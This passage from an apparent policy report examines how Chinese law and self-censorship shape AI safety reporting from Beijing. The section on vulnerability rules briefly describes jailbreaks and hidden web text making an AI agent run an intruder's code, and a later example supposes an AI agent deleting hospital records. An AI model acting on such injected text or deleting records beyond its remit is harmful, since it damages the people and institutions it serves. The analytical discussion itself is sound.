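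Taken literally, these rules would bar a private policy group from commenting on China's AI diplomacy on its own WeChat account without a license, which it can't get. In practice, Chinese academics often comment on public affairs online, and regulators don't pursue all of them. But the rule gives officials an easy reason to close an account whose posts have annoyed them. A new regulation from five agencies repeats the requirement for companies that distribute content across several online channels (Mok 2026, *互联网信息内容多渠道分发服务管理规定*).

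### Whether the rules reach an English newsletter on a foreign site

Concordia AI publishes its English newsletter on Substack, an American platform. Chinese officials can't order Substack to delete an issue the way they could with WeChat, but they can still punish the people who wrote it.

The National People's Congress's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) applies when either the act or its consequences occur in China. It therefore covers an editor who writes in Beijing, wherever the text is stored. It also covers Chinese citizens who write abroad. It can apply to foreigners abroad only if the crime carries a minimum sentence of at least three years and is also punishable where they committed it, so a British researcher in Oxford runs much less risk than a Chinese co-author in Beijing.

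The police penalties cover acts within China, which would normally include writing and sending an article from Beijing. The content and licensing rules also apply to activity within China, but neither specifies whether that includes an English newsletter that staff write in Beijing and publish on a foreign server for readers abroad. The rules would certainly cover a Chinese version on WeChat.

Connecting to a foreign platform can create a separate legal problem. China blocks many foreign websites, and regulations from the 1990s require international internet traffic to pass through state-approved channels. The police can fine people up to 15,000 yuan for using other routes. Companies can lease approved international lines from the state telecom carriers. Many individuals use unapproved virtual private networks (VPNs), and the police never contact them. But in 2023 Chinese media reported that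 police in the city of Chengde had confiscated more than a million yuan from a programmer who had used a VPN to work for a foreign company. The police could therefore act against a publisher for using an unapproved connection, regardless of what it published. There is no public information on how Concordia AI's staff connect.

Officials seem to pay less attention to English text than to Chinese text. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), by a GovAI fellow in AI Frontiers, examines 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. All four English originals appeared to be freely accessible in mainland China, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

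The Chinese versions were more cautious. A financial news provider published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, though it was central to all four essays. The author thinks individual writers and editors probably made these changes without instructions from the state.

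This is decent evidence that critical English text can remain available where the same text in Chinese would not. It is weaker evidence about a Beijing publisher, because Amodei lives in the United States and has no office in China that police could visit. Concordia AI is also prominent enough for officials to notice, and they could easily find out what it tells foreigners. It reported that the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, and a newspaper of the state news agency Xinhua had covered its model-testing platform.

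### Two economists who lost their positions or their voice

Two cases from 2024 show what can happen to experts who are close to the government. On 12 December, Gao Shanwen, chief economist at the state-owned firm SDIC Securities, told a forum in Washington that nobody knew China's real growth rate. He said it might have averaged around 2% over the previous two or three years, compared with an official figure of about 5%. *China has launched an investigation against an economist* (Perepechko) quotes the remarks and notes that the webcast was still online.

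Gao had often advised the government. Wei (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Xi Muzzles Economist In Drive To Silence Criticism* that Xi Jinping was furious, ordered an investigation and then told the authorities to discipline Gao. *Chinese Economist Silenced by Authorities*, in Asia Business Daily, reports that he was also banned from public speaking. The authorities acted against him even though he had spoken abroad, at an event with a foreign host.

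Zhu Hengpeng was deputy director of the Institute of Economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a leading state think tank. He reportedly disparaged the economy, and perhaps Xi Jinping, in a private WeChat group. The authorities detained him in April 2024 and put him under investigation, according to AOL's *Top Chinese economist disappears after criticising Xi Jinping in private chat*. In September 2024, The Independent reported that he had last appeared in public at an event in April.

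What Zhu said is much less certain than what Gao said. Freedom House notes that the specifics are unclear, while investingLive (2024) mentions a veiled reference to Xi's mortality. If that is right, the insult to Xi may have mattered more than Zhu's comments on the economy. The accounts of both men's punishment also rely on unnamed sources in the same newspaper. Gao's speech is on video, but there is no public record of Xi's anger or his orders.

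### How far economics is a guide to AI

The limits on economic commentary are a useful warning, but they probably overstate the risk of discussing AI safety. Gao publicly doubted the official growth figure, which is a measure of the leadership's performance. AI safety has no comparable figure, and an expert who warns about dangerous models is usually agreeing with official policy.

Both men also worked for the state, which can discipline its staff without proving a crime. According to investingLive, the investigation of Zhu coincided with a campaign at his academy in which Party members in leadership roles signed pledges of discipline. Staff at private companies are less exposed to this kind of pressure, but researchers at CAICT, the state laboratories and the public universities are in much the same position as Zhu.

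An AI report resembles Gao's remark more closely when it questions an official success. For example, a Beijing group might tell an audience in Washington that most Chinese companies had ignored the safety commitments they signed, and that the ministry responsible had overstated their compliance. Like Gao's remark, this would contradict an official claim in front of foreigners.

The economists' cases also show that a subject can become more dangerous to discuss over time. Freedom House says censorship of economic comment was an old practice that had recently taken "a darker turn". AI is increasingly important to China's economy and its rivalry with the United States, so remarks about AI that were safe in 2024 may not stay safe.

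### Criticism that officials accepted

Chinese experts criticize policy in public, and the government sometimes concedes. In 2023 the legislature published a draft of the public security law that would have punished people for clothing or symbols that hurt "the feelings of the Chinese nation". Tong Zhiwei, a constitutional scholar in Shanghai, asked on the social media platform Weibo who would decide what those feelings were. The public had already submitted 39,000 comments when The Standard published *Public security law changes spark concern*. Law professors also objected to wider police powers in the draft, as The East is Read's *Law professors attempt to push back expansion of police powers* describes.

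The legislature dropped the clause in 2024. Liang's *China drops controversial ‘hurt feelings’ clause from public security admin law* reported that a member of the legislature's law committee called the proposal subjective and open to misinterpretation, much as critics had. But the critics had spoken during an official comment period, so the episode doesn't show that they could have attacked the finished law as freely.

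Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the academy where Zhu Hengpeng worked, has made similar criticisms of AI law. In a long essay, which Concordia AI summarized for English readers, he called China's AI rules fragmented, poorly coordinated and weakly implemented. He rejected the idea of developing AI first and regulating it later, and he wanted the State Council to have the power to suspend dangerous AI development. He had also led one of two groups of scholars that drafted model AI laws. His criticism was severe, but it targeted gaps in the system, and his proposed remedy would give the central government more power.

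Warnings about extreme risk are also common. A report from an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes, mentioned dangers to "even human survival". In April 2026 two prominent Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, appeared on US Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on existential risk from AI. The minister of state security published a warning about AI that September. A Beijing publisher can therefore write that AI might cause a catastrophe without going beyond what senior people in China already say.

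### Which subjects are open, sensitive or closed

There is no public official list of what an AI safety report may discuss. The rules and cases suggest that subjects fall into three rough groups, though some could fall into a different group depending on who is writing and how.

China-based organizations can report on technical papers, published policies and foreign companies. Summarizing a public document reveals nothing the government wanted to hide, and criticizing an American laboratory does not offend Chinese officials. Even poor safety results for Chinese models can be published. CAICT, a state body, tested 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. In one test, people without expertise got working attack code in about a third of their attempts. A private group that published equally harsh results might be treated less favorably.

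Criticizing a ministry or a named national champion is sensitive, and so is reporting on disputes among officials. No rule bans these subjects outright, but officials could easily treat an unwelcome claim as a rumor, a distortion of policy or harm to the state's interests. Disputes among officials are also hard to document, because most of the evidence is internal and secrecy rules may protect it.

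Publishers can still approach these subjects through public documents. After the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes, Concordia AI's newsletter pointed out that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address AI safety. It concluded that experts, not yet the top political leadership, were driving the discussion of frontier risk there. The newsletter reached this useful and slightly unwelcome conclusion without quoting any insiders.

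Four subjects are closed in practice:

- **The competence of the leaders.** Zhu's case suggests that even a private chat can be dangerous. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes how censors suppressed online discussion after a microphone caught Xi talking with Vladimir Putin about living to 150. One user reported that a joke about it on WeChat never reached the colleague he had sent it to.
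- **Surveillance in Xinjiang.** The authorities treat criticism of ethnic policy as a threat to national unity. The rights lawyer Pu Zhiqiang was convicted over seven Weibo posts about policy toward minorities in Tibet and Xinjiang, according to Luo.
- **Censorship as a harm.** A publisher can describe content controls neutrally, as CAICT did when it wrote that Chinese tests of AI models focus more than foreign ones on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. To list that compliance among the harms of AI would be to condemn a central government policy.
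- **The security services' own use of AI.** Here the political danger comes on top of the secrecy rules, and the agencies concerned are the ones that investigate offenders.

Western researchers often count surveillance and censorship among the main misuses of AI. The Hong Kong democracy activist Law could describe how Chinese platforms use AI to delete political posts because he was writing for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington. When a report from Beijing covers AI misuse by criminals and terrorists but not by the state, the omission is not evidence that state misuse is rare.

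## What may be gathered and sent abroad: secrecy, data and security rules

China's speech rules apply at publication, but its secrecy, data and security laws apply earlier, when a researcher interviews an official, copies a document or emails a file to a colleague abroad. These laws probably cause more of the gaps in AI safety reports than the speech rules do, because the evidence foreign readers most want, such as companies' internal tests and accounts of accidents, is unpublished.

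Several of these laws depend on whether information affects "national security and interests", which officials decide case by case. Messingschlager (2026) argues in *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies* that this vagueness is a means of control, and that the risk falls on the people least able to bear it, such as local partners and junior staff. The authorities are not known to have used these laws against an AI safety publisher, so any estimate of the risk rests on the wording of the laws and on cases from other fields.

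### State secrets and work secrets

The revised State Secrets Law took effect on 1 May 2024. Article 2 defines a state secret as a matter that relates to "national security and interests", that officials have classified through a legal procedure, and that only certain people may know for a certain time. Article 13 lists the fields in which secrets arise, including major state decisions, diplomacy, and science and technology. Classified papers should carry one of three secrecy markings, so a researcher who receives one usually knows it is classified. In AI policy, state secrets plausibly include China's negotiating position for talks with the United States and assessments of military AI.

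Article 64 of the 2024 revision also requires state bodies to protect work secrets, which are matters that are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. Outsiders have no list of work secrets to check, and almost anything that embarrasses a ministry could qualify, such as the minutes of a drafting meeting or an internal count of companies that skipped a required test.

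The duty to keep work secrets falls on the body that holds the information and on its staff, so its main effect is to keep sources from talking. An official who describes a meeting to a researcher risks their career, though the researcher may not have broken any rule. A publisher with seats on official committees is in a more awkward position, because its staff hear such information as members and are expected to keep it confidential.

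Sending information abroad increases the legal risk. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who steals, spies out, buys or "unlawfully provides" state secrets or intelligence for a foreign organization or person. The usual sentence is five to ten years, and especially serious cases can lead to life imprisonment. In a 2001 interpretation, the Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence" as matters concerning national security and interests that have not been made public or, under the relevant rules, should not be. A document can meet that definition without being marked secret. Emailing notes of a conversation with an official to someone abroad might therefore be a crime, even if keeping them in China would not be.

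### Espionage law and the raids of 2023

The revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July 2023. Besides secrets and intelligence, Article 4 now covers "other documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests. Someone in China who steals, buys or unlawfully provides such material for any foreign recipient, including a company, university or private person, commits espionage under the law. When the conduct falls short of a crime, Article 54 lets state security officers detain the person for up to 15 days and impose a fine.

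The law doesn't specify which unclassified documents relate to national security. A translation of a published AI standard almost certainly doesn't, but a database of police contracts for AI surveillance might, even if the researcher compiled it from public notices. The collection can show something that no single notice does.

Two cases in the months before the law took effect made foreign firms and scholars take it seriously. On 20 March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients considering a deal. They detained five Chinese employees and closed the office. All five were free by March 2025. Messingschlager notes that the raid did not concern academia, but that many people took it as a warning about collecting information.

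In July 2023 Beijing's statistics bureau found that Mintz had carried out 37 surveys for foreign clients without approval. It confiscated about 5.3 million yuan of income and fined the firm the same amount, roughly $1.5 million in all. This is the publicly known penalty, and it did not come from espionage law.

The second company was Capvision, a consultancy that arranges paid conversations between clients and industry experts. On 8 May 2023 state television showed officers searching its offices and announced raids in several cities. According to the broadcast, Capvision had received more than $70 million from foreign companies between 2017 and 2020. A court had sentenced one of its experts, a researcher at a state-owned company, to six years in prison for supplying secrets and intelligence abroad. The authorities ordered Capvision to correct its practices but did not announce a fine like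 the one on Mintz.

Neither firm worked on AI safety, and both sold private findings to foreigners, whereas Concordia AI gives most of its findings away. But a paid call with an engineer at a state-owned company resembles how a policy researcher would learn what a laboratory does in private. The Capvision case also shows that the interviewee can go to prison.

### Surveys for foreign clients

Mintz was fined under rules on foreign-related surveys that the National Bureau of Statistics issued in 2004. The rules cover any survey that a foreign organization or person commissions, funds or helps to run, and any survey whose results go to a foreign organization or person. A foreign organization may not run the survey itself and must hire a Chinese firm with a special license. Each social survey also needs its own official approval.

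A "social survey" includes collecting information "by questionnaire, interview, observation or other means". If a European university paid a Beijing group to ask 2,000 people whether they fear AI, the group would need a licensed firm and would have to submit the questionnaire before the first interview. Read literally, the rules would also cover twenty interviews with AI engineers for the same university, though many academics conduct interviews without applying.

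It is less clear whether a poll needs approval if a Chinese group pays for it and publishes it in English. Foreigners can read the results, as they can those of any poll on a public website, but the measures don't specify whether publishing results counts as providing them to foreigners. Where approval is necessary, officials see the questions in advance. Designers may then drop a question, such as whether people trust the government to control AI, and the published results won't show that it was considered.

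### Data about people and "important data"

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, regulates information according to the harm it could do. Article 31 applies export rules to "important data", which must pass a security assessment before it is sent abroad. The CAC's measures define important data as data that "may endanger national security, economic operation, social stability, public health and safety" if someone leaks or misuses it. Taken alone, that definition could cover the logs of a failed AI system at a power company. Illegally exporting important data can bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan in serious cases.

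In March 2024 the CAC relaxed the rule considerably. Organizations now have to treat data as important only if a regulator has told them it is or has published a notice saying so. Data from academic cooperation can leave China freely if it contains neither important data nor personal information. A group that exports benchmark scores can therefore be fairly confident that this law doesn't stop it, but no one can be that confident about the espionage law.

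The Personal Information Protection Law covers even a recorded interview or a spreadsheet of survey answers with names. Under Article 39, anyone who sends personal information abroad must tell the people concerned who will receive it and why, and must obtain their "separate consent". The 2024 rules exempt most small data exporters from filing a contract with the CAC, unless they send sensitive details such as health records or religious beliefs. Exempt exporters must still inform the people concerned.

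This law doesn't cover properly anonymized information, so publishers have a good reason to write "a researcher at a leading laboratory" instead of a name. This protects the source, but foreign readers can't check who made the claim or whether that person was in a position to know.

### Software flaws, and whether a jailbreak is one

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 commits the state to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment" for AI, which safety groups can cite in support of their work. Article 28 also restricts such groups, because it requires anyone who tests systems for security, or publishes information on vulnerabilities, viruses or attacks, to follow "relevant state provisions".

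For vulnerabilities, those provisions are rules that the industry ministry, the CAC and the police ministry issued in July 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Under Article 9, people who find flaws may not publish them before a fix is available, unless they first agree on this with the company and report to the authorities. They also may not release tools made for exploiting a flaw, or give information on an undisclosed flaw to "overseas organizations or individuals" other than the product's provider.

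In late 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, software widely used on servers, and told the American foundation that maintains Log4j. China's industry ministry suspended a cooperation agreement with the company for six months because it hadn't promptly informed the ministry as well.

It is unsettled whether these rules apply to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A literal reading suggests they do. The rules cover software, and a Chinese national standard describes a vulnerability as an exploitable defect or weakness that arises at any stage of a product's life. A prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to culture a pathogen exploits a weakness of this kind.

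On the other hand, the rules are written for flaws that have a specific location and can be repaired. A jailbreak may work six times in ten, stop working after an update and then work on another company's model, and no patch reliably removes it. Chinese researchers also regularly publish papers on jailbreaks, with no known penalty under these rules. Attacks on AI agents look more like ordinary vulnerabilities. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent run an intruder's code, a regulator could easily call that a security flaw.

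If the rules do apply, they hamper international testing. A Beijing laboratory that found a dangerous jailbreak in an OpenAI model could tell OpenAI, the provider, but could not tell Britain's AI Security Institute until the flaw was public, even if the institute was testing the same model.

Chinese law may not be the reason a report gives an attack's success rate but leaves out the prompts. Western laboratories also often withhold working prompts, to avoid helping attackers.

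### The export controls of October 2026

Since 2001, China has kept a catalog of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation, shows that the 2025 revision added battery manufacturing. AI entered the catalog in a small way in 2020, when the government restricted recommendation algorithms like the ones TikTok uses.

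On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed a much larger addition. Announcement No. 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026) lists 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. It proposes an outright ban for 14 of the 40 and licensing for the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November.

| | Examples in AI |
|---|---|
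| Export banned | AI that generates and mutates malicious code; core technology of models trained on sensitive national data; agents for national defense and critical infrastructure |
| License required | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities; models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities |
| Outside the controls | Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers; access to a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) |

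*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models already above the size threshold. *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes the banned training material as "core data", the Data Security Law's term for a category more sensitive than "important data".

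The proposal is less strict than it sounds. In the commerce ministry's published answers to reporters, a spokesperson said that open-sourcing AI technology, joint research that uses foreign resources, and participation in international standards would all qualify for an automatic license, granted more or less on filing. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but it could also qualify for one if the servers are the company's own cloud. Concordia AI led its 29 October newsletter with the controls, describing them in the title as "not the end of open weight". A column published outside China, the Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), similarly argues that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of models now but is making clear that it could.

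One part applied immediately and lasts until the new catalog takes effect. It requires anyone exporting a listed technology to first register the recipient, country, purpose and expected price with the commerce ministry. Exporters must decide for themselves whether a technology is listed. The requirement covers selling technology to a foreign party, licensing it for use abroad, transferring control of its owner to foreigners, and any other case the ministry specifies.

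Publishing a safety report does none of these things. Readers of a sentence such as "the model completed 40% of the hacking tasks" learn what a model can do but do not gain the means to do it. According to the spokesperson, something counts as an export if it moves restricted technology from China to another country. Research findings and evaluation scores therefore very probably fall outside the controls.

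To measure whether a model can find software flaws, testers often build a program that lets it search code and try attacks. That program may itself be a technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which is on the draft list. If it also gets the model to write malware, it comes close to the banned category. A Beijing group that wanted to lend a restricted tool privately to a foreign institute might need a license, unless the loan counted as joint research, but releasing the same tool publicly would get automatic approval. The spokesperson did not address whether an author may submit a paper to a foreign journal if it describes a restricted method that is not yet public.

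Officials can also define exports far more broadly. A 2025 rule on rare earth technology counted teaching, consulting, joint research and displaying a technology to foreigners as ways of exporting it, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. China later suspended the rule and has not proposed the same wording for AI, but that wording, if applied to AI, would cover an ordinary research visit.

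### Databases that close and people who can't travel

These rules also reduce what researchers and other readers abroad can check for themselves. In April 2023 the California Digital Library announced that parts of CNKI, the main database of Chinese journals and theses, would be unavailable because of a government audit. Access returned by April 2024. Messingschlager takes the episode as evidence that officials can withdraw and restore such access at will. He also cites a study of Chinese policy documents, which found that only about 80% of links still worked after two years and that availability depended partly on whether a policy concerned daily life or national security.

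Commercial data became harder to get at about the same time. Wind, a Chinese financial data company, stopped giving some foreign clients access to company registration records. In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the restrictions were partly a response to American think tanks, which had used open Chinese sources to study subjects including the Chinese army's purchases of AI. Officials restricted access to the records even though the researchers had broken no secrecy law.

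Foreign readers therefore rely more on publishers in Beijing, who can still open these databases, while it gets harder to check those publishers' work. For a policy document, the problem is manageable if the publisher links to the Chinese text and somebody saves a copy. It's much worse for ownership records, which readers need to find out who controls an AI company.

Travel limits affect what foreigners can learn in person. Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law lets the authorities stop Chinese citizens who might endanger national security abroad from leaving the country. Informal limits seem more common. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek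 had to hand in their passports. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, and no published order sets out who may not travel.

The limits don't stop everyone. Concordia AI visited the United States in autumn 2026. The authorities may be less concerned about policy staff than about engineers who know how a model was trained. If so, foreign audiences are more likely to meet people who can explain China's policies than people who have seen a company's failed tests.

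### How the rules would shape one report

Suppose a Beijing group is planning an English-language report with a European university on how Chinese companies handle dangerous AI capabilities. The group has six pieces of evidence. The risk ratings below are estimates, since no court has ruled on a case like this.

| Evidence | Main rules | Risk | What a careful author would print |
|---|---|---|---|
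| A published regulation | None on secrecy; speech rules cover the commentary | Low | A full summary, with a link and a saved copy |
| An interview with an official | Work secrets; Article 111 if the notes go abroad | High | Only what the official or the ministry has also said in public |
| A company's internal safety test | Trade secrets and contracts; possibly important data | Moderate with the company's consent, high without | Results that the company has approved, or an average across unnamed companies |
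| The author's own test of an open-weight model | Vulnerability rules, if they cover jailbreaks; export controls on some tools | Low for scores, moderate for attack methods | Scores and test design, without working attacks |
| A public opinion survey | 2004 survey rules; personal information law | Low with approval, moderate without | Totals, the exact questions and the name of the licensed firm |
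| An incident that nobody has reported | Cybersecurity Law; vulnerability rules; state or work secrets if a government system failed | High | A general description of the type of failure, or nothing |

The author can safely send the regulation anywhere and only has to decide how bluntly to judge it. The interview is far more dangerous for the official than for the author. Suppose the official describes a meeting where two ministries disagreed about who should test AI models. Removing the official's name may not protect them if only a dozen people attended. A careful author would use the remark only to decide where to look, then cite published government documents that suggest the same thing. Readers would see a cautious inference from those documents, without knowing that someone at the meeting had confirmed it.

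The main danger in reporting the company's test is revealing trade secrets. Under Article 219-1 of the Criminal Law, anyone who unlawfully provides trade secrets to a foreign organization can go to prison for up to five years, or longer in serious cases. The group therefore needs written permission, and the company will probably want to see the text. If the model passed eight tests and failed two, the company may agree to publish only the eight passes, which would make the table accurate but very misleading. An author can reduce the damage by stating how many tests the company ran and how many results it allowed to be published.

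The group can run its own test of an open-weight model without anyone's permission, because it can download the model. If it finds a serious jailbreak, the cautious course is to tell the developer first, wait, and then publish the attack's success rate. Sending the prompts to the European partner during the wait is the step most likely to break the vulnerability rules. Of the five unpublished items, this test is the easiest for an outsider to confirm, because the partner could download the same model and repeat the test on its own computers.

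The survey needs approval before the fieldwork begins because the European university's involvement brings it under the 2004 rules. A group that has already sent out the questionnaire without approval can't fix this by editing the report, and it should not pass the raw answers to its partner if they contain names. If officials removed questions, the group could print the full questionnaire as approved, so that readers can at least see which subjects it left out.

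Suppose the sixth item is an AI agent that deleted records at a hospital, and that the hospital and the developer both kept quiet. Since November 2025, CAC rules have required operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours. If the accident met the threshold, publishing it would also reveal that the operator broke the law. The police could treat an account without official confirmation as a rumor, and the personal information law would apply to patient records. The author could alert the regulator privately and write that agents with access to medical records "can" delete them, but readers would not learn that this had happened. Once the hospital or a newspaper has publicly described the accident, the author can cite that account at much lower risk.

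## How limits turn into tone and choice of subject: what research on self-censorship shows

A rule changes a report only when somebody acts on it. An official may order a cut, an editor may guess at what officials would dislike, or a manager may protect a useful contact. The authorities may also have decided years earlier which groups could exist. The first three can leave traces in a report, though often faint ones, while the last leaves almost none.

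### Orders to remove something

Suppose an official phones a Beijing group and tells it to delete a paragraph on how few companies answered CAICT's request for safety data. If the paragraph was already online, comparing a saved copy with the live page will reveal the deletion. If it was still in draft, readers may notice only that a figure from earlier editions is missing. There is no public evidence that any AI safety publisher has received such an order.

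Researchers know much more about what censors remove from social media. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, and then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They covered 85 topics, from the artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analyzed a random sample of about 127,000 posts from 3.7 million.

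The three authors tested whether censors remove criticism of the state or posts that might bring people together to act, whatever those posts say about the government. The evidence fitted the second theory far better. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* (2013) quotes the authors' conclusion that Chinese people are "individually free but collectively in chains". The authors compared the share of posts removed when discussion of a topic surged with the share removed at other times. For events linked to protest or other collective action, the share rose by 27 percentage points on average during surges, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. It fell slightly for events about policy and for other news. During collective action events, censors removed about 80% of posts, whether the posts attacked the government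 or supported it.

The study found two exceptions, pornography and criticism of the censors. The second could affect anyone writing about the political tests that Chinese chatbots must pass.

In a 2014 follow-up, the same authors opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted their own posts, with randomly assigned content. The results supported the original finding and also showed that many sites hold some posts for review before anyone can read them, which the first study could not detect.

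Later work has narrowed the claim. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, reexamined it in light of the government's consultation campaigns, in which officials invite comments on a policy. The government may tolerate criticism it has asked for without tolerating criticism in general. Shao, in *The Dilemma of Criticism*, ran a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals that distinguished complaints about the government's performance, such as poor public services, from challenges to the Party's right to lead. Censors tended to allow the first and block the second, and censorship was far more likely when a text combined them. The sample is small, but the distinction fits the cases of the scholars who criticized draft laws without being punished.

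If AI policy works the same way, a Beijing group can probably write that officials enforce AI rules unevenly. It would take a much bigger risk by writing that enforcement is uneven because the Party controls the regulator, or by asking Chinese engineers to sign a letter refusing certain work.

These studies support only a limited conclusion. The 2013 data date from before Xi Jinping took power and come mostly from ordinary people writing in Chinese, not from organizations that could lose their office and registration. More importantly, King and colleagues could count only the posts people wrote, not those they held back out of fear.

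### Caution when nobody knows where the line is

Suppose an editor in Beijing has good evidence that the CAC did not act on a breach of its own AI rules. Nobody has told her not to print it, but she writes only that "implementation remains uneven." The typical sign of self-censorship is a sentence like this, which reports a problem without saying which agency is responsible. Another sign is inconsistency between publishers that cover the same subject.

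The best-known account of self-censorship in China is Perry Link's 2002 essay *The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, which ChinaFile republished. Link, an American scholar of Chinese literature, compares the authorities to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier above dinner guests. The snake rarely moves, and its silent message is "You yourself decide". The guests adjust their behavior, and after a while the adjustments feel natural.

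Link argues that the vagueness is deliberate, and he gives four reasons why it is useful to the state:

- A vague accusation frightens more people. If nobody knows why the police arrested one scholar, every other scholar has to wonder whether they are doing the same thing.
- It makes each person give up more. Someone who doesn't know which act was wrong becomes careful about all of them.
- It helps interrogators. When the sociologist Li Shaomin asked why he was under arrest, his captors answered that he knew the reason himself. A suspect who has to guess may confess to things the police had not heard about.
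- It lets officials pick their targets. If a rule bans something that many people do openly, officials can use it against whomever they like and still appear to be following the law.

The first two apply most directly to a publisher. Link describes a young professor who canceled a research trip to China after a wave of arrests in 2001, although she studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. She didn't think her topic was dangerous, but she didn't know what was.

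He acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal. Friends had told him a dozen or so stories of police warnings, and he could not confirm another writer's estimate of "hundreds and thousands". He contrasts China with the Soviet Union, which gave its censors handbooks of forbidden phrases. This contrast is overstated for the news media, because Chinese propaganda offices do send editors specific orders, many of which have leaked. It probably holds better for a small policy group, which is less likely to receive such orders.

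In The Wire China's *Perry Link on Living with the Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2025), Link stands by his anaconda metaphor but thinks people inside China now accept the situation more than they did when he came up with it. He compares them to hikers who walk around a boulder on the path without thinking of blowing it up. When someone speaks out, relatives are often the first to object. If he is right, an editor may not think of a cut as censorship, and asking her whether she censors herself would not reveal much.

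Stern and Hassid (2012) write in *Amplifying Silence* that punishment, prison and violence affect far fewer than 1% of Chinese journalists and lawyers, so something else must restrain the rest. They attribute part of this restraint to "control parables", which are stories people tell each other about someone who went too far. The tellers seldom know why the authorities acted, so they supply a reason themselves, and that reason becomes the lesson of the story.

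People could, for example, take the raid on the Mintz Group as a warning not to collect data for foreigners, not to skip survey approval, or not to work for Americans. Someone in AI policy who draws the first lesson might stop sharing incident data with a British institute, while someone who draws the second would only apply for approval. Nobody has documented which stories AI policy staff in Beijing tell about such cases.

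The uncertainty need not be deliberate. In work published in 2012, Rachel Stern and the political scientist Kevin O'Brien studied how lawyers, journalists and NGO leaders who were pushing for change saw the Chinese state. Outside some well-guarded forbidden zones, these people received mixed signals because different parts of the state wanted different things. Stern and O'Brien found it hard to tell whether anyone intended this, though mixed signals do help officials contain dissent with little effort and keep their options open. The signals on AI safety also seem mixed. The minister of state security publishes warnings about AI, while regulators barely react when Chinese models fail tests of severe risk. Publishers will write more boldly if they take their cue from the minister rather than the regulators.

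### Protecting access to officials and companies

Suppose a group tests 15 models and finds that a developer it advises has the weakest safeguards against biological misuse. The group might include the score in a table but not mention it in the text. Over several reports, readers could notice that the group writes more gently about its partners than about other developers, even though it reports scores for both in the same way.

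Link's essay has examples from outside China. In 1999 an American scholar turned down a television interview about the religious movement Falun Gong. No one had threatened him, but he didn't want to lose access to fieldwork in China. After an analyst at an investment firm wrote a negative report on a Chinese state oil company, two of the firm's executives flew to Beijing with the analyst to apologize.

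The strongest quantitative evidence on access comes from Chen and Han (2025), in *The Media and Foreign Powers*. In May 2019 the Chinese government suddenly blocked several foreign news websites. It seems to have picked them for their popularity in China rather than for particular articles, which makes the episode close to an experiment. Chen and Han compared six British and American outlets that lost access with 18 whose status did not change, using more than a million articles from January 2018 to April 2020.

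After the block, the six outlets' news about China became more negative than the other outlets', and they wrote more often about human rights. Their coverage of Russia and Iran did not change in the same way, so they had not simply become harsher on authoritarian governments. Their opinion articles and their news about markets and growth did not change significantly either.

The study is good evidence that losing access to Chinese readers changes coverage, but weaker evidence that self-censorship is the reason. The most obvious explanation is that the outlets had been holding back and then stopped, but Chen and Han offer others that could also be true. An outlet that has lost its Chinese readers may spend less on reporting from China and rely more on outside critics, and its remaining readers may want different stories.

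A Beijing group has more to lose than a newspaper in London, which risked losing some readers but not its office or its staff's freedom, so the group is probably under more pressure to censor itself. If the pattern by topic also holds in Beijing, self-censorship should affect reporting on test scores and paper counts least, and reporting on topics close to human rights, such as surveillance, most.

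### Only acceptable groups survive to publish

Suppose two groups want to work on AI risks in Beijing. One plans to document how the police use AI, and the other plans to study whether chatbots help people make pathogens. The first group never finds a supervising unit, or loses its lease after a year, while the second is invited to join a standards committee. Ten years later, readers abroad have many reports from the second group and few or none from the first. This can happen even if the second group believes everything it wrote.

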